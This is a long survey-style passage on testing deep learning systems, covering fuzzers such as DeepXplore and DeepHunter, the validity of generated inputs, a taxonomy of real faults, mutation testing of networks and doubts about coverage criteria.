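Pei and colleagues tested 15 models, three each for handwritten digits, ImageNet photographs, driving images, PDF malware and Android malware. ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. From 2,000 seeds per model, DeepXplore found 789 to 2,000 inputs that caused disagreement, with the fewest for a PDF model and the most for each Android model. It took less than a second per input on average on a laptop. In three runs on MNIST, including the neuron term reduced the number of disagreements, for example from 871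 to 776, but the saved images differed more from their seeds. Pei and colleagues regard this larger difference as greater diversity.

The search becomes harder as the models become more alike. When the training sets of two versions of a small digit network differed by 10,000 images, DeepXplore needed 257 steps on average to find an input on which they disagreed. It needed 616 when the sets differed by 100 images, and found no disagreement within 1,000 steps when they differed by one. Differential testing is therefore a poor way to compare a model with a barely changed successor.

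Pei and colleagues also used the saved inputs for retraining. They labelled each one by majority vote among the models, which only works if the majority is usually right. Adding 100 of these inputs to the training data improved the accuracy of three digit-recognition networks by 1 to 3% more than adding 100 random or adversarial images.

### DeepTest changes the weather

Tian and colleagues presented DeepTest at ICSE 2018. DeepTest can blur, shift, scale, shear or rotate an image, change its brightness or contrast, or add rain or fog. They tested the models that placed second, third and sixth in a Udacity competition to predict steering angles from a car's camera images.

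The program can also apply two random changes to an image and measure neuron coverage. If the changed image activates new neurons, the program saves it as a new starting point and gives priority to the same changes. Starting from 100 images, this search raised neuron coverage in one part of Chauffeur from 46% to 88%.

Some changes to an image alter the correct answer. If a tester rotates a road scene by 30 degrees, the right steering angle may no longer be the one the driver chose. Tian and colleagues therefore counted errors from a simple change only if the model's average error on the changed images stayed close to its average error on the originals. This filter removes many false alarms, but it would also exclude a change that the model handles badly on nearly every image. Tian and colleagues did not apply the filter to rain, fog or combined changes.

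At λ = 5, DeepTest reported 6,339 errors:

| Change | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple changes | 152 | 129 | 49 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 |
| Combined changes | 89 | 65 | 666 |

Almost two thirds of the errors come from one model in fog. They may well share a single cause, so the total is a poor measure of how many different problems the models have. The total also depends heavily on the tolerance, with fog errors falling from 9,018 at λ = 1 to 2,801 at λ = 10. Tian and colleagues checked the reported errors themselves and judged 130 to be false alarms, though they describe this check as subjective and approximate.

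They also retrained the Epoch model on about two thirds of the rain and fog images and tested it on the rest. Its mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain, and it did not get worse on the original images.

### The fuzzing loop

Coverage-guided fuzzers for networks follow the same loop as those for ordinary programs, but also check that each mutated input is still usable. TensorFuzz, which Odena and Goodfellow (2018), in *TensorFuzz*, describe, and DeepHunter, from Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *DeepHunter*, fill in these steps differently:

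| Step | TensorFuzz | DeepHunter |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a seed | favours recently added inputs | favours groups of inputs it has rarely used |
| Mutate | adds random noise to images or edits single characters of text | changes contrast, brightness, blur or noise; may also shift, scale, shear or rotate, but only once |
| Check validity | optional limit on the change to any pixel | limits either the number of changed pixels or the size of the change |
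| Report a failure | when a condition set by the tester is met | when the prediction changes although the meaning should not |
| Keep the input | if its activations are far from all stored ones | if it raises one of six coverage scores |

TensorFuzz measures coverage by the distance between inputs' activations. It stores a list of activations for each input it keeps, often from just the last layer or the one before it. It keeps a new input only if the distance from its activations to the nearest stored list exceeds a chosen limit. This works for many kinds of network, but the tester has to choose the layer and the limit by trial and error.

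Odena and Goodfellow looked for failures that they could recognise without labels. They trained an MNIST network with a deliberately unsafe calculation that could produce "not a number" instead of a result. None of the MNIST images triggered the fault. In each of ten runs, their tool, TensorFuzz, found an input that did, while random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples each.

Odena and Goodfellow also compared an MNIST network with a quantised copy, which stored its numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 to save memory. The two networks agreed on all 10,000 test images. TensorFuzz mutated images to look for disagreements and found them for about 70% of its starting images, whereas random search with the same number of mutations found none. The mutations could change each pixel by up to 0.4, which is a large change if pixels run from 0 to 1, but Odena and Goodfellow expected nearly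 all the images to remain unambiguous.

TensorFuzz also fuzzed a small language model trained on Shakespeare, searching for prompts that made the model produce any of ten forbidden words. In 24 hours, it triggered six of the words, and random search triggered one.

DeepHunter's validity check is meant to ensure that a mutated image still shows what the original did. A mutation that changes only a small share α of the pixels can change each by any amount, but if it changes more, every pixel must change by less than a fraction β of the full brightness range. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, for example, a mutation could change up to 78 of an MNIST image's 784 pixels by any amount, or change all of them by less than 51 brightness levels out of 255. After a shift or rotation, DeepHunter compares later versions with the shifted or rotated image, because almost every pixel would seem to have changed if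 it compared them with the original.

Xie and colleagues ran DeepHunter for 24 hours with each of six criteria on seven networks for MNIST, CIFAR10 and ImageNet, starting from 500 or 1,000 images that the network classified correctly. Across the seven networks, it found about 19,500 error-triggering inputs with neuron coverage and between 34,600 and 54,200 with the other five criteria. On one CIFAR10 network, it found no errors with neuron coverage. Nothing raised coverage after 24 groups of inputs, so the fuzzer could only make single changes to images it already had, and these were too mild to cause a mistake.

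In the conference version of *DeepHunter*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2019) reported that 98% of the mutated images were valid and kept the meaning of their seeds. They also reported that DeepHunter found more defects, and a wider variety of them, than TensorFuzz or DeepTest.

A fuzzer can underuse much of its starting data, depending on how it chooses seeds. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) compared three ways of choosing seeds on four image collections, starting with all the test images that the network classified correctly. Only 7% of these images led to a failure with TensorFuzz's rule, compared with 65% with DeepHunter's and 78% with a new rule that spreads the mutations more evenly. The choice of coverage criterion mainly affected the running time, which averaged about two hours for the fastest criterion and more than two days for k-multisection coverage.

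Vekariya and colleagues then retrained the networks on the failures. Accuracy on other fuzzed images rose by an average of 77.5 percentage points, and accuracy on the original test images fell by only 0.37 points. The gain was so large partly because they saved only images that the original network got wrong, so its accuracy on such images started very low. The retrained network had also already seen the same kinds of distortion.

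### Searching near the decision boundary

The tools above change the pixels of a real image, so the inputs they generate rarely differ much from the original data. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) describes two alternatives that change a more compact description of the image.

One approach is to write the description by hand. DeepJanus, an earlier tool by Riccio and Tonella, represents a handwritten digit as a set of curves and moves their control points. It searches for varied digits near the decision boundary, where a small change can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. These digits show where a network stops working, which obvious failures may not show. However, the approach needs a good description of the subject, and Riccio and Tonella found none for complex photographs.

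Alternatively, a generative model can learn the description from data. A variational autoencoder (VAE), the kind of model behind input distribution coverage, can also turn its short lists of numbers back into images. A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. In both cases, each image corresponds to a point in a latent space, and moving the point produces a new image. Sinvad changes one of the point's coordinates at a time and favors changes that bring the tested network closer to an error. Feature Perturbations instead changes the activations in the generative model's early layers.

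Recent work combines generative models with boundary search. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) describes a method that chooses two points in a GAN's latent space and adjusts the mixture of them until the resulting image lies near the boundary. It also notes the growing use of diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise step by step. It criticises an existing benchmark for adding untargeted noise to these models, which gives the tester little control over the result.

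In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) studied truncation, which keeps latent points close to the average so that the images look more typical. They compared random truncation with a method that mixes latent points and refines the mixture by binary search, using MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR10. Mixing found more faults, and its images were more varied and more often valid.

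### Are the failures real?

A network trained only on digits will label even a picture of random dots as a digit. No answer would be right, so a developer learns little from the "error". Riccio and Tonella (ICSE 2023) call an input valid if a person can confidently give it one of the labels the network was built to use, even if it doesn't look realistic. For metamorphic tests, the correct label must also stay the same after the input is changed. If a generator gradually turns a 5 into a 6 and the network answers "6", the test reports a failure although the network is right.

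To measure both problems, Riccio and Tonella ran five generators on MNIST, on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and on ImageNet. Each generator produced 100 images per digit collection and 20 for ImageNet, all of which the tested network got "wrong". The seeds were always fives or pizzas. Two people judged each image, from a pool of 220 recruited online, and the analysis left out images on which they disagreed. Each cell below gives the percentage of images that people considered valid, followed by the percentage of those valid images that kept their label:

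| Generator | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DLFuzz | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
| Sinvad | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
| DeepJanus | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | not tested |

DLFuzz, which adds slight noise to the pixels, produced the most valid images overall. Most of Sinvad's images for SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, looked like house numbers, but only 9% of these valid images still showed a five. Multiplying that 9% by the share of valid images suggests that about 8% of Sinvad's reported failures on SVHN were real.

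These results are strong evidence against trusting raw failure counts, but they don't give a fixed error rate for each tool. The study used one class per dataset and few ImageNet pictures. It also modified DeepXplore to test one model instead of comparing several. This change matters because differential testing doesn't assume that the label stays the same. If an image of a 5 has been altered until it clearly shows a 6, and two networks disagree about it, at least one of them is still wrong.

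One way to address the validity problem is to filter out invalid images automatically. Riccio and Tonella tried two filters that reject images a variational autoencoder cannot reconstruct well. The filters agreed with people 78% of the time, but some of their mistakes were systematic. On MNIST, they accepted only 35% of DeepXplore's images, many of which had a slightly grey background instead of a black one, while people accepted 81%. On ImageNet, they accepted everything, including the Sinvad images that people could not recognise. The filters measure how much an image resembles the training data, not whether it shows anything meaningful, and they do not check its label.

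For that reason, *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) used no automatic filters. It trained 15 generators, based on VAEs, GANs and diffusion models, and had 364 people judge the images that caused errors. Human judging is sound for a study but labor-intensive for routine testing. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) proposes a compromise based on active learning, in which people label a limited number of selected images and a program learns from those labels to judge the rest. It evaluates the method on industrial images and a public dataset derived from CIFAR10.

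Riccio and Tonella also suggest limiting the total change to an image and keeping a generative model's activations within the range seen in training. Feature Perturbations already restricts activations this way but Sinvad does not, which may explain Sinvad's poor results on house numbers and photographs. Vekariya and colleagues, however, reject strict limits on pixel changes because real fog or a change in lighting alters the whole image.

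### From a wrong angle to a crash

Even when an image is valid and the network's answer is clearly wrong, the error may not cause the system that uses the network to fail. Tian and colleagues describe many of the errors they found as potentially fatal, but they only compared steering angles on recorded images, without having the models control a car. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) calls this model-level testing and contrasts it with system-level testing, in which the network controls a car and a failure is an event such as leaving the road.

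In a moving car, the model's output affects the next camera image, which doesn't happen when the model is tested on recorded images. A car travelling at 15 metres per second and pointing one degree off course drifts sideways by about a metre in four seconds. A single error may do no harm if the model then corrects the drift, but a poor model may make only small errors and never correct the resulting drift.

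*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) describes two models that had similar errors on recorded images and often deviated from the correct steering angle. In simulation, one completed most of its trips while the other crashed on every one, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. The crashing model had made one large, brief error in a turn, which barely affected its average error.

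Large individual errors are more informative than averages. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that every large error on recorded images corresponded to a severe safety violation in simulation, but many violations built up from errors too small to stand out. A large error on a single image is therefore good reason to suspect the whole system, but a car whose model makes no large errors may still drive off the road.

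A follow-up, *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021), again concluded that recorded images are not enough. Simulation is slower and only approximates the road, but the follow-up cites robotics work in which simulated tests revealed most of the bugs that engineers had found outdoors, as well as several that outdoor tests could not have detected.

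## What counts as a fault in deep learning software?

When a simulated car leaves the road, that is a failure. The fault is the mistake that caused it, and the model's output does not show where that mistake lies. The correction depends on the cause, which may be mislabelled training data, an error in the training program, an unsuitable network design or a bug in the library that carries out the calculations.

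*Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues, 2024) describes two cases from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. In one, a digit classifier was only 10% accurate, about the same as guessing. The training program rescaled the training labels where it should have rescaled the test data, probably because of a typo. Correcting this raised the accuracy to 95%. In the other, a model predicted zero whenever the correct value was negative. Its output layer used ReLU, which never returns a negative number, so more training could not have fixed the problem.

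A model can give a wrong output without having a fault. Jahangirova and colleagues count a problem as a fault only if the model's behaviour is inadequate for its task and the root cause is a human error during development or training. By this definition, a digit-recognition network that misclassifies 1.64% of its test images may have no fault, depending on how accurate someone decides it needs to be.

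### A taxonomy of real faults

Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues combined public records with interviews to find out what goes wrong in practice (*Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, 2019, presented at ICSE 2020). The public records came from projects that use TensorFlow, Keras or PyTorch. The researchers read 1,059 items, made up of 477 Stack Overflow discussions and, from GitHub, 311 code changes and 271 bug reports and proposed fixes. At least two people labelled each item with the cause of the problem. Only 149 items described a fault specific to deep learning, and many of the rest were ordinary programming errors.

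They then interviewed 20 people, half of them researchers and half practitioners, for an average of 37 minutes each. The interviews yielded another 226 examples. The researchers grouped all 375 examples from the bottom up into 92 types of fault, under five main categories:

| Category | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | the structure of the network | too many layers, or an unsuitable activation function |
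| Tensors and inputs | the shape, type or format of an array of numbers | a 5 × 5 array where the network expects 5 × 10 |
| Training | the data, its preparation or the training settings | wrong labels, or a poorly chosen learning rate |
| GPU usage | the use of graphics processors | a reference to the wrong device |
| API | calls to the library's functions | a missing or misplaced call |

Training is the largest category of faults. The public records and the interviews turned up very different problems. Wrong array shapes came up 21 times in the public records and five times in the interviews, while a lack of training data came up 14 times in the interviews and never in the public records. A shape error usually stops the program with a message that a developer can paste into a question online, but nobody on a website can supply missing data. Of the 92 fault types, 27 came only from the interviews.

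Another 21 developers answered a survey about 15 groups of faults. At least half had run into faults from each of 13 groups. Almost all (95%) had run into problems with training data, and 78% of those said that such problems took a lot of effort to find and fix. The taxonomy is therefore good evidence about which faults exist, but its counts are a poor guide to how often they occur, because the researchers picked the most viewed Stack Overflow questions and the projects with the most bug reports. One interviewee called Stack Overflow and professional work "completely different worlds".

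### Making faulty networks on purpose

Mutation testing needs faults, and a tool can create them in a program like fare() by changing one symbol at a time. In *DeepMutation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proposed sixteen mutation operators, or rules for making a mutant, for neural networks. Eight change the training data or the training program, so the network must be retrained. The other eight edit the weights or layers of an already trained network.

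| What the operator changes | Retraining | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | yes | duplicate examples, give them wrong labels, remove them, change their order, add noise |
| Training program | yes | remove a layer, add a layer, remove activation functions |
| Trained weights and neurons | no | add noise to weights, shuffle a neuron's weights, block a neuron, flip the sign of its sum, swap two neurons |
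| Trained layers | no | skip a layer, add a layer, remove activation functions |

Editing a trained network to make a mutant takes almost no computation, whereas retraining one requires a full training run, but the edited mutants are less realistic. When Humbatova and colleagues compared these operators with their taxonomy, every retraining operator except the one that reorders data matched a real type of fault. None of the editing operators did, because developers do not accidentally make changes such as swapping two neurons in a finished network. Together, the sixteen operators represented only six of the 92 types. Ma and colleagues had said that they were trying to measure how good a test set is, not to imitate human mistakes.

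A mutation score for networks also needs its own definition. In ordinary mutation testing, one test is enough to kill a mutant. A network's test set may contain 10,000 images, and almost any change to the weights will alter the label of at least one of them, so nearly every mutant would die. *DeepMutation* therefore counts classes. A test set kills class c of a mutant if it contains an image of class c that the original network labels correctly and the mutant does not. Then

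score = (classes killed, added up over all mutants) / (number of mutants × number of classes).

Suppose a digit network has two mutants. One mislabels some 3s and some 8s that the original labels correctly, and the other mislabels only some of those 8s. There are ten classes for each mutant, so the test set has killed three out of a possible 20, and its score is 15%. The tool also discards any mutant that mislabels more than 20% of the images the original labels correctly, because such a mutant is too easy to detect.

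Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021) based *DeepCrime* on real faults. They went through three studies of deep learning bugs, including the taxonomy, and left out faults that crash the program, because any test would notice those. From the rest they derived 35 operators and implemented 24, all of which require retraining the network. Five change the training data, and five change regularisation, the settings that keep a network from memorising its training data. Four change settings such as the batch size (how many examples the program processes before it updates the weights) or the number of epochs (passes over the training data). The others change activation functions, initial weights and biases, the loss function, the optimiser and the validation data.

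The tester can vary the strength of most of these operators. Deleting 99% of the training data makes a mutant that any test set can kill, while deleting 0.1% makes one that probably behaves like the original. *DeepCrime* uses binary search to find the strength at which the test set starts to kill the mutant. It first checks whether the test set kills the mutant at 99%, then tries about 50%. If the test set kills that mutant too, the search continues in the lower half of the range, and otherwise in the upper half. It stops when the remaining range is about five percentage points wide.

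The mutation score is calculated from these boundaries, with the training data as the reference because the network should be most sensitive to the examples it learned from. If the training data kills every mutant with more than 5% of the data deleted, and the test set kills only those with more than 25% deleted, the score for this operator is (99 − 25)/(99 − 5) = 0.79. A mutant that even the training data cannot kill is probably equivalent to the original, and it does not count against the test set.

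### Deciding when a mutant is dead

The ordinary rule for killing a mutant assumes that a program gives the same result each time. But training starts from random weights, so two runs of an unchanged training program produce networks that disagree on some inputs. If a tester trains the original and the mutant once each and finds a difference, the mutation may not be the cause.

Jahangirova and Tonella proposed a statistical rule in 2020, and *DeepCrime* adopted it. The tool trains both the original and the mutant 20 times and measures the accuracy of all 40 networks on the test set. The test set kills the mutant if two conditions hold:

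- The p-value is below 0.05. This is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the mutation had no effect.
- The effect size, Cohen's d, is at least 0.5. This is the difference between the two average accuracies divided by the typical spread (standard deviation) within each group.

An invented example with five runs each shows how the rule works. The figures are accuracies in per cent:

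| Run | Original | Mutant A | Mutant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.9 | 98.7 | 98.5 |
| 2 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 98.7 |
| 3 | 99.0 | 98.9 | 98.6 |
| 4 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 98.8 |
| 5 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| Average | 99.0 | 98.9 | 98.6 |

Each column has a standard deviation of 0.158. For mutant B, d is 0.4/0.158 = 2.5, and a t-test, a standard comparison of two averages, gives a p-value of 0.004, so the test set kills mutant B. A tester who had trained only one network of each kind could have missed the difference, since the original's fifth run and mutant B's fourth both scored 98.8%. For mutant A, d is 0.1/0.158 = 0.63, which is large enough, but the p-value of 0.35 is too high, so mutant A survives.

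The verdict on mutant A also depends on the number of training runs. With 25 runs of each network and the same averages and spread, the p-value would fall to 0.03 and mutant A would count as killed. *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated *DeepCrime*'s test with different sets of trained networks and found that the same mutation could be killed with one set and survive with another.

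A more awkward defect is that a test set that kills a mutant can stop killing it when tests are added. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *New Formulation of DNN Statistical Mutation Killing for Ensuring Monotonicity*, demonstrated this on MNIST with a mutant that had a different batch size. They trained 20 instances each of the original network and the mutant, then enlarged the test set by 100 images at a time. The test set killed the mutant at 800 images but not at 900. Both networks presumably got the same extra images right or wrong, which diluted the difference in accuracy. Because the mutation score can fall when a tester adds inputs, it is a bad guide to which inputs to add.

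The paper's solution is to run the statistical test on each input separately. Suppose 17 of 20 originals label an image correctly, but only 11 of 20 mutants do. Fisher's exact test, which suits small tables of counts, gives a p-value of 0.082, so this image does not kill the mutant. If 18 originals had been correct, the p-value would be 0.031 and the image would kill it. The formula printed in the paper gives only the probability of one exact table, which is 0.034 in the first case. The p-value of 0.082 also includes every table at least as uneven. A test set kills the mutant if any image in it does, so adding images cannot reverse a kill.

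This fixes one problem but risks false positives. A test set of 10,000 images means 10,000 statistical tests, and some may give p-values below 0.05 by chance, even if the "mutant" is just another copy of the original. Kim and colleagues reduce this risk by letting the tester require more than one killing input, but they left experiments with the new rule to future work.

All of these rules multiply the time spent on retraining. The experiments in *DeepCrime* covered five models, for tasks from digit recognition to estimating where a person is looking, and needed 13,400 training runs. *TensorMutation* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2026) cites a comparison in which mutation analysis of one small digit-recognition network took more than 123 hours with *DeepCrime* and less than 49 minutes with DeepMutation++, a 2019 extension of *DeepMutation* that only edits trained networks. Tools that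 edit trained networks must still account for the randomness of training, but *MuFF* (2025) points out that none of the earlier ones did so when calculating a mutation score. MuFF also edits trained networks, and it automatically checks whether its results are stable.

### How much mutants resemble real faults

Mutation testing assumes that tests that detect small artificial faults will also detect larger real ones. This assumption is called the coupling effect, and experiments on ordinary programs support it. *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (2021) argues that the classical assumptions do not carry over directly to machine learning, so researchers have to check them again.

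Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, compared mutants with 86 real faults from four public collections. They had a faulty and a corrected version for each fault, and used DeepCrime and DeepMutation++ to make mutants of the corrected version. They trained every model five times. For each test input they calculated the killing probability, the share of runs in which the corrected model was right and the mutant (or the faulty model) was wrong.

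They compared these probabilities in two ways. For example, on a test set of three inputs, a mutant might have killing probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and the real fault might have 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6. The smaller values for each input are 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which sum to 0.6.

- Coupling strength divides this by the mutant's total, 0.8 + 0.2 + 0 = 1. The result, 0.6, indicates how far the inputs that expose the mutant also expose the fault.
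- Behavioural similarity divides it by the sum of the larger values, 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2. The result is 0.3. It is lower because the mutant does not reproduce everything the fault does.

*DeepCrime*'s retrained mutants had the highest median coupling strength for 56 of the 86 faults and the highest median similarity for 64, counting ties in their favour. Both advantages were statistically significant. Even these mutants did not closely resemble real faults, though. Median similarity ranged from about 0.15 to 0.25 for *DeepCrime*'s individual operators and stayed below 0.20 for the editing operators.

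Severity explains part of the mismatch. *DeepCrime* looks for mutants that are hard to kill, while developers are more likely to notice and report faults that ruin the model. In a follow-up with five program faults from one collection, *TensorMutation* found that four caused roughly 4 to 120 times as many errors as *DeepCrime*'s mutants. If a fault causes 120 times as many errors as a mutant, their similarity cannot exceed 1/120, whichever inputs are involved.

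*TensorMutation* (November 2026) also tries to produce realistic mutants without retraining. It uses a second network, trained on 25,252 pairs of original networks and *DeepCrime* mutants, to predict how a given mutation would change a new model's weights, then applies those changes directly. On 12 real faults, the median similarity was 0.181 for *TensorMutation*, 0.130 for *DeepCrime* and 0.058 for DeepMutation++. Random changes of the same size as the predicted ones reached 0.117. Only the advantage over DeepMutation++ was statistically significant, so it is unclear whether the tool's results come from learning what faults do or mostly from making changes of a suitable size. The experiments covered only multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network like the digit classifier with two inner layers.

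### The shortage of real faults

Studies like these are only as good as their collections of real faults. Researchers on Java programs can use Defects4J, which contains 835 faults from 17 projects. For deep learning, Jahangirova and colleagues examined five collections with 490 faults and found 305 that they could check against the original source. They asked four things of each fault:

1. Does the faulty code match the code that the developer posted?
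2. Does the correction match the one given in the source?
3. Is the training data the same?
4. Is that data realistic?

Only 47 of the 305 faults (15.4%) met all four criteria. In one failed case, the collection's version of a network had 3,557 output neurons where the original had nine, and it used a different loss function. For the model that never predicted negative numbers, the collection's version was trained on the list of correct answers shown in the question, cut into eight columns, instead of on the original data.

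The researchers then tried to reproduce 90 faults, a number higher than 47 because they dropped the two conditions on training data for errors in array shapes, where the data hardly matters. They ran each faulty and corrected version 20 times and reproduced 49 of the faults, or 54%. Three of the collections they criticised supplied 67 of the 86 faults in the comparison of *DeepCrime* and DeepMutation++. That comparison probably still ranks the two tools correctly, since the gap appeared in all four collections, but it cannot show how closely either tool imitates the mistakes of working developers. Most of the faults also come from small models, with 3 to 29 layers.

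### Bugs in the libraries

The taxonomy leaves out bugs inside the libraries, which can break a network even when its data and training program are correct. As in ordinary software, a bug in PyTorch or TensorFlow has a location in the code, and the maintainers can confirm and fix it. Testers still face the oracle problem, because nobody has a list of correct results for thousands of mathematical functions on large arrays. Most tools therefore use differential testing, which compares the results of two ways of doing the same calculation.

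At ICSE 2019, Pham, Lutellier and colleagues presented *CRADLE*, a tool that ran 30 trained networks on different Keras back ends and compared the outputs. Back ends are the libraries that do the calculations, and at the time Keras could run the same network on TensorFlow, Theano or CNTK. Tiny differences are normal because computers round numbers, so the tool reported only large ones. It then compared the results layer by layer to find where the difference suddenly grew. *CRADLE* found 12 bugs and 104 distinct inconsistencies. Like other differential testing, it misses mistakes that the back ends share, and it tests only the functions that existing networks use.

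Fuzzing each function directly reaches more of the library, but random arguments rarely work. A function may need a four-dimensional array and a whole number that fits its size, and Python code does not usually declare this. FreeFuzz, which Wei, Deng and colleagues described in *Free Lunch for Testing* (ICSE 2022), learns what valid arguments look like by running documentation examples, the library's own tests and publicly available models, and recording the arguments each function receives. It then mutates those arguments and looks for crashes, different results on a CPU and a GPU, and unexpectedly slow calculations. FreeFuzz covered 1,158 functions in PyTorch and TensorFlow and found 49 bugs, of which developers confirmed 38 as previously unknown.

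FreeFuzz tests one function at a time, so it can miss bugs that appear only when several functions work together. Language models can write whole test programs because their training data contains a lot of code that uses these libraries. In *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Fuzzers*, Deng, Xia and colleagues (2023) used one model to write short programs and another to create variants by replacing parts of them. Their tool, TitanFuzz, found 65 bugs, more than 40 of which developers confirmed as new. Its successor, FuzzGPT (ICSE 2024), gave the model examples of programs that had triggered bugs in the past, to steer it towards unusual code. It found 76 bugs, 49 of them confirmed as new. These totals cannot be used to rank the tools, because each tool tested different versions of the libraries, after developers had fixed some of the earlier bugs. They are still firmer evidence than most failure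 counts for networks, because the libraries' maintainers agreed that something was wrong.

### Repairing a trained network

If the fault lies in the data or the training program, the natural repair is to correct it and train again. Retraining can be expensive and may introduce new errors, so some researchers edit the trained weights instead. Arachne, a tool by Sohn, Kang and Yoo, starts with a set of misclassified inputs and looks for weights that both contribute strongly to the output and would reduce the error if changed. It then searches for new values for these few weights, rewarding changes that correct errors and penalising those that spoil correct answers. However, every weight affects the classification of many inputs. A programmer can correct the fare for 12-year-olds without changing any other fare, but a new weight that corrects a 3 misclassified as an 8 may also cause real 8s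 to be classified as 3s. The repaired network therefore needs testing on inputs that were not used in the repair.

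## Does higher coverage mean better testing?

Developers who have retrained or repaired a network need to know whether their tests are thorough enough. Coverage measures this only if test suites with higher scores also tend to find more failures. The papers on *DeepGauge* and surprise adequacy showed that coverage rises when a tester adds adversarial samples. But these samples are known failures, and a score that rises when they are added may not help testers find new ones.

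### Early doubts

Two short papers questioned coverage at ICSE 2019, in the session where Kim, Feldt and Yoo presented surprise adequacy. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (Sekhon and Fleming, 2019) argues that a coverage criterion must ensure that tests exercise every part of a network's internal decision-making. It found that neuron coverage does not ensure this, since corner-case behaviour can still turn up after neuron coverage reaches 100%.

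In a preliminary exploration reported in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) found adversarial samples throughout the small regions into which coverage criteria divide the activations, while natural images were very sparse. They concluded that earlier tools had probably found failures by searching for adversarial samples rather than by reaching high coverage. DeepXplore's results on MNIST fit this explanation, since its search found fewer disagreements when it also tried to activate new neurons.

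### Raising neuron coverage on purpose

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) built test suites with different levels of neuron coverage and checked whether suites with higher coverage were better. They used six image classifiers and two driving models. Each suite started with 100 images, spread evenly over the classes, which they altered with a PGD or C&W attack. They added a term to the attack's objective that pushed the activations in a chosen layer towards an even spread, which activates more neurons. They produced 2,095 suites by varying the weight of this term and other settings.

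They judged each suite by the share of its images that fooled the network (defect detection), how natural the images were by automatic measures, and how evenly the network's answers were spread over the classes. For each quality, they calculated 64 correlations with neuron coverage across different networks, attacks and activation thresholds. A correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and they counted only values of at least 0.7 as support for coverage. Only two of the 64 correlations reached that level for defect detection, one for naturalness and three for evenness.

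The cutoff of 0.7 makes these results look somewhat worse than they are. On ResNet56, a CIFAR10 classifier, five of the six coefficients for defect detection at thresholds above zero were between 0.52 and 0.59. The larger problem is that the coefficients are inconsistent across networks. With the same attack and threshold, two closely related MNIST networks had coefficients of −0.23 and 0.76, so a tester with a new network cannot know in advance which kind of result to expect.

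The method also trades attack success for coverage, because an attack that must activate more neurons has less freedom to fool the network. The average success rate fell from 65% without the extra term to 35% at its highest weight. The results may therefore not apply to suites that reach high coverage by other means. To check this, Harel-Canada's group also analysed suites from DeepXplore and DeepTest. The only strong positive correlation they found was with evenness, for DeepTest.

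Generating test inputs to raise coverage can bias them toward one class. In one experiment, researchers took 300 digits that a network classified correctly, 30 from each class, and altered them to raise neuron coverage by about 40%. Afterwards, 45% of the network's answers were "8". Images of an 8 tend to activate more neurons than images of other digits, so making other digits resemble an 8 is an easy way to raise coverage.

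Harel-Canada and colleagues also question the goal of activating every neuron. If one neuron detects cars and another detects stop signs, a single image containing both activates both neurons, so full coverage does not require an image of a car without a stop sign. They recommend combining neuron coverage with other goals, such as naturalness, and do not call it useless. They also point out that researchers have similar doubts about code coverage in ordinary programs.

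### Coverage and robustness across 100 networks

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, studied whether coverage is related to robustness, a network's ability to withstand small changes to its inputs. They trained 25 networks on MNIST or CIFAR10 and attacked each with FGSM, JSMA and C&W. They then retrained each network three times, each time adding the samples from one attack, bringing the total to 100 networks. The experiment took more than 6,100 GPU hours.

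They measured the relationship with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares how two measures rank every pair of networks. The coefficient is 1 if the measures always agree and −1 if they always disagree. Neuron coverage had coefficients between −0.16 and −0.29 with the CLEVER score, which estimates how much an input can change before the network labels it differently. Ignoring ties, −0.29 means that the two measures ranked about 65% of the pairs in opposite orders. Coverage correlated positively with robustness only for strong neuron activation coverage on CIFAR10, and that correlation was weak.

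We can learn little about thorough testing from this comparison, though, because Dong's group ran the same test suite on every network trained on the same data. The differences in coverage came from the networks. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl give an example of two equally good networks that use different activation functions. The first uses sigmoid, whose outputs are always above zero, so a single input can bring its neuron coverage close to 100% at a threshold of zero. The second uses tanh, whose outputs range from −1 to 1, so its coverage will be much lower even with exactly the same tests.

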